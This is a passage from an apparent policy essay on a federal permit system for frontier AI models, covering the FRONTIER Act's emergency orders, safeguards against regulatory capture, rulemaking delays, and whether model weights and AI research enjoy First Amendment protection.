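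FRONTIER's emergency powers would have improved on the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how they would work under the July text:

1. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would expire after 45 days.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. Renewing it would take a fresh finding.
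3. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
4. The developer could seek a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court.
5. Congress would receive every order.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still avoid the procedure by citing different grounds. The June letter to Anthropic was based on export control law, and officials could use that law again unless Congress also prevented this.

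### Which safeguards would help?

Publishing the permit criteria is the best protection against both dangers, because outsiders can't show that officials bent a rule if they have never seen it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against relying on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is possible. The licensor could publish the danger level that triggers a refusal but keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train models to pass.

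**Written reasons for each decision** let a court or a journalist compare cases, and they also protect the licensor. In a case that Mark and Scher discuss, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment. A developer that lost more permits than its competitors might try the same argument, and the licensor could answer with written evidence of the developer's safety failures.

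Licensing board members without financial ties are harder to find in a young field, where many experts own shares in a developer. Britain's embryo authority limits practitioners to a minority of seats and bars them from the chair. An AI licensor could do the same, require new staff to sell their shares, and keep them from working on their former employer's applications for two years.

**Developers could pay fees into a common fund** according to their size, and the licensor would assign auditors and pay them from the fund. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the company it audits. Under FRONTIER's July text, the regulator would collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registration, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

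Random audits can catch problems that nobody reports. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 experiments a year and puts ten in too low a tier. Inspectors who examine 20 at random have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. The law should set a minimum number of audits, unlike the 2026 pathogen policy, which sets only a maximum.

**Protecting whistleblowers** matters most when the evidence is inside the company. FRONTIER's July text would let anyone report a serious safety incident to the regulator in confidence, but confidentiality does not stop an employer from guessing who spoke and firing them. California's law forbids retaliation, but its main protection covers employees whose job includes managing the most serious risks, so it may not cover an engineer in another department who notices a problem.

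**Deadlines** limit delay, but the law has to specify what happens when officials miss one. Automatic approval rewards a company for overwhelming an understaffed office with paperwork, and under automatic refusal the office faces no penalty for delay. A better rule would let the applicant ask a court to order a decision within days, and would require the office to publish every missed deadline.

Applicants who are refused a permit can be protected by a right to appeal to a court. But a licensor captured by the companies it regulates will mostly err by granting permits it should refuse, and the applicants will not challenge those decisions. Outsiders therefore need some right to sue, perhaps only when officials skipped a required test or gave no reasons. A broader right could let competitors delay every release.

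Mark and Scher think a court may also require a hearing before a company loses a license it already holds. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. Courts allow exceptions for emergencies, such as seizing diseased food, so a regulator could probably stop a dangerous model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

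### Why a permit system needs a statute

Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency has the power to require AI permits. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plant rules in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If an agency claimed that an old statute let it require AI permits, it would probably lose in court.

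Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and nobody challenged them in court before Trump revoked the order. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher think it might let the government collect information on large training runs but consider it too risky a basis for controlling releases.

Even with a statute, issuing the rules takes time. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment at least 30, and review of the final rule another 90. Together these steps can take 210 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Getting approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can add more than six months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI permitting from these steps.

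Exempting the regulator from public comment entirely would be a mistake, because comment is one of the few stages at which outsiders can see what companies have asked for. Congress could let the regulator change a threshold or test immediately, then require it to take comments and confirm or withdraw the change within a few months. FRONTIER's July text keeps public comment but gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. Because the usual process takes longer, a court might read the deadline as permission to skip some of the White House review.

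### Is a model protected speech?

The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing, so it matters a lot whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export Snuffle, his encryption program. A federal court treated the source code as speech, because programmers read and discuss it. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. The case set no binding precedent, but later courts have made similar distinctions between what software expresses and what it does.

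Mark and Scher think model weights are closer to object code, since people don't use billions of numbers to convey ideas to each other. A training algorithm is more like speech because people write it, teach it and argue about it, and a research paper is plainly speech. The text a model produces would probably also count as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on any of these questions, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to write the law on the assumption that speech protection is strong.

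A law that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint. Courts can still accept a licensing system if it meets four requirements: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. These requirements overlap heavily with the safeguards against capture. If a court decided that the current federal review was compulsory and restricted speech, a secret standard with no appeal would fail at least two of the four.

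Many safety laws require applicants to prove that a product is safe. If models are speech, the fourth feature would instead require officials to show why a model is too dangerous to release, which is harder when the science is uncertain. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring specific tests, so that a missing or failed test would justify refusing a permit.

Whether a test would hold up in court also depends on its subject. Courts are far more suspicious of rules aimed at particular ideas than of rules that ignore what is said. A test of whether a model can break into a network is mostly about conduct, while a review of its political answers, like China's, would almost certainly be struck down. A ban on instructions for biological weapons falls between the two. Mark and Scher think it could survive even the strictest review, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training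 terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

### Could the government make AI research secret?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for controlling knowledge as well as products. Under the Act, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a professor with no government funding. Mark and Scher suggest that Congress could similarly classify the most dangerous AI research.

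Stopping publication is much harder to defend in court than licensing a model. The government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the secrecy rule was constitutional.

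The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in practice. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard, but many companies and universities already have the chips needed to use a better training method. Secrecy would give officials another way to hide mistakes, as when the Atomic Energy Commission hid its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor.

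Congress therefore has a stronger case for licensing the training and release of models than for restricting papers about them. But if papers remain unrestricted, better methods will keep spreading to developers too small to need a permit, so the licensor will have to be able to lower its thresholds as those methods spread.
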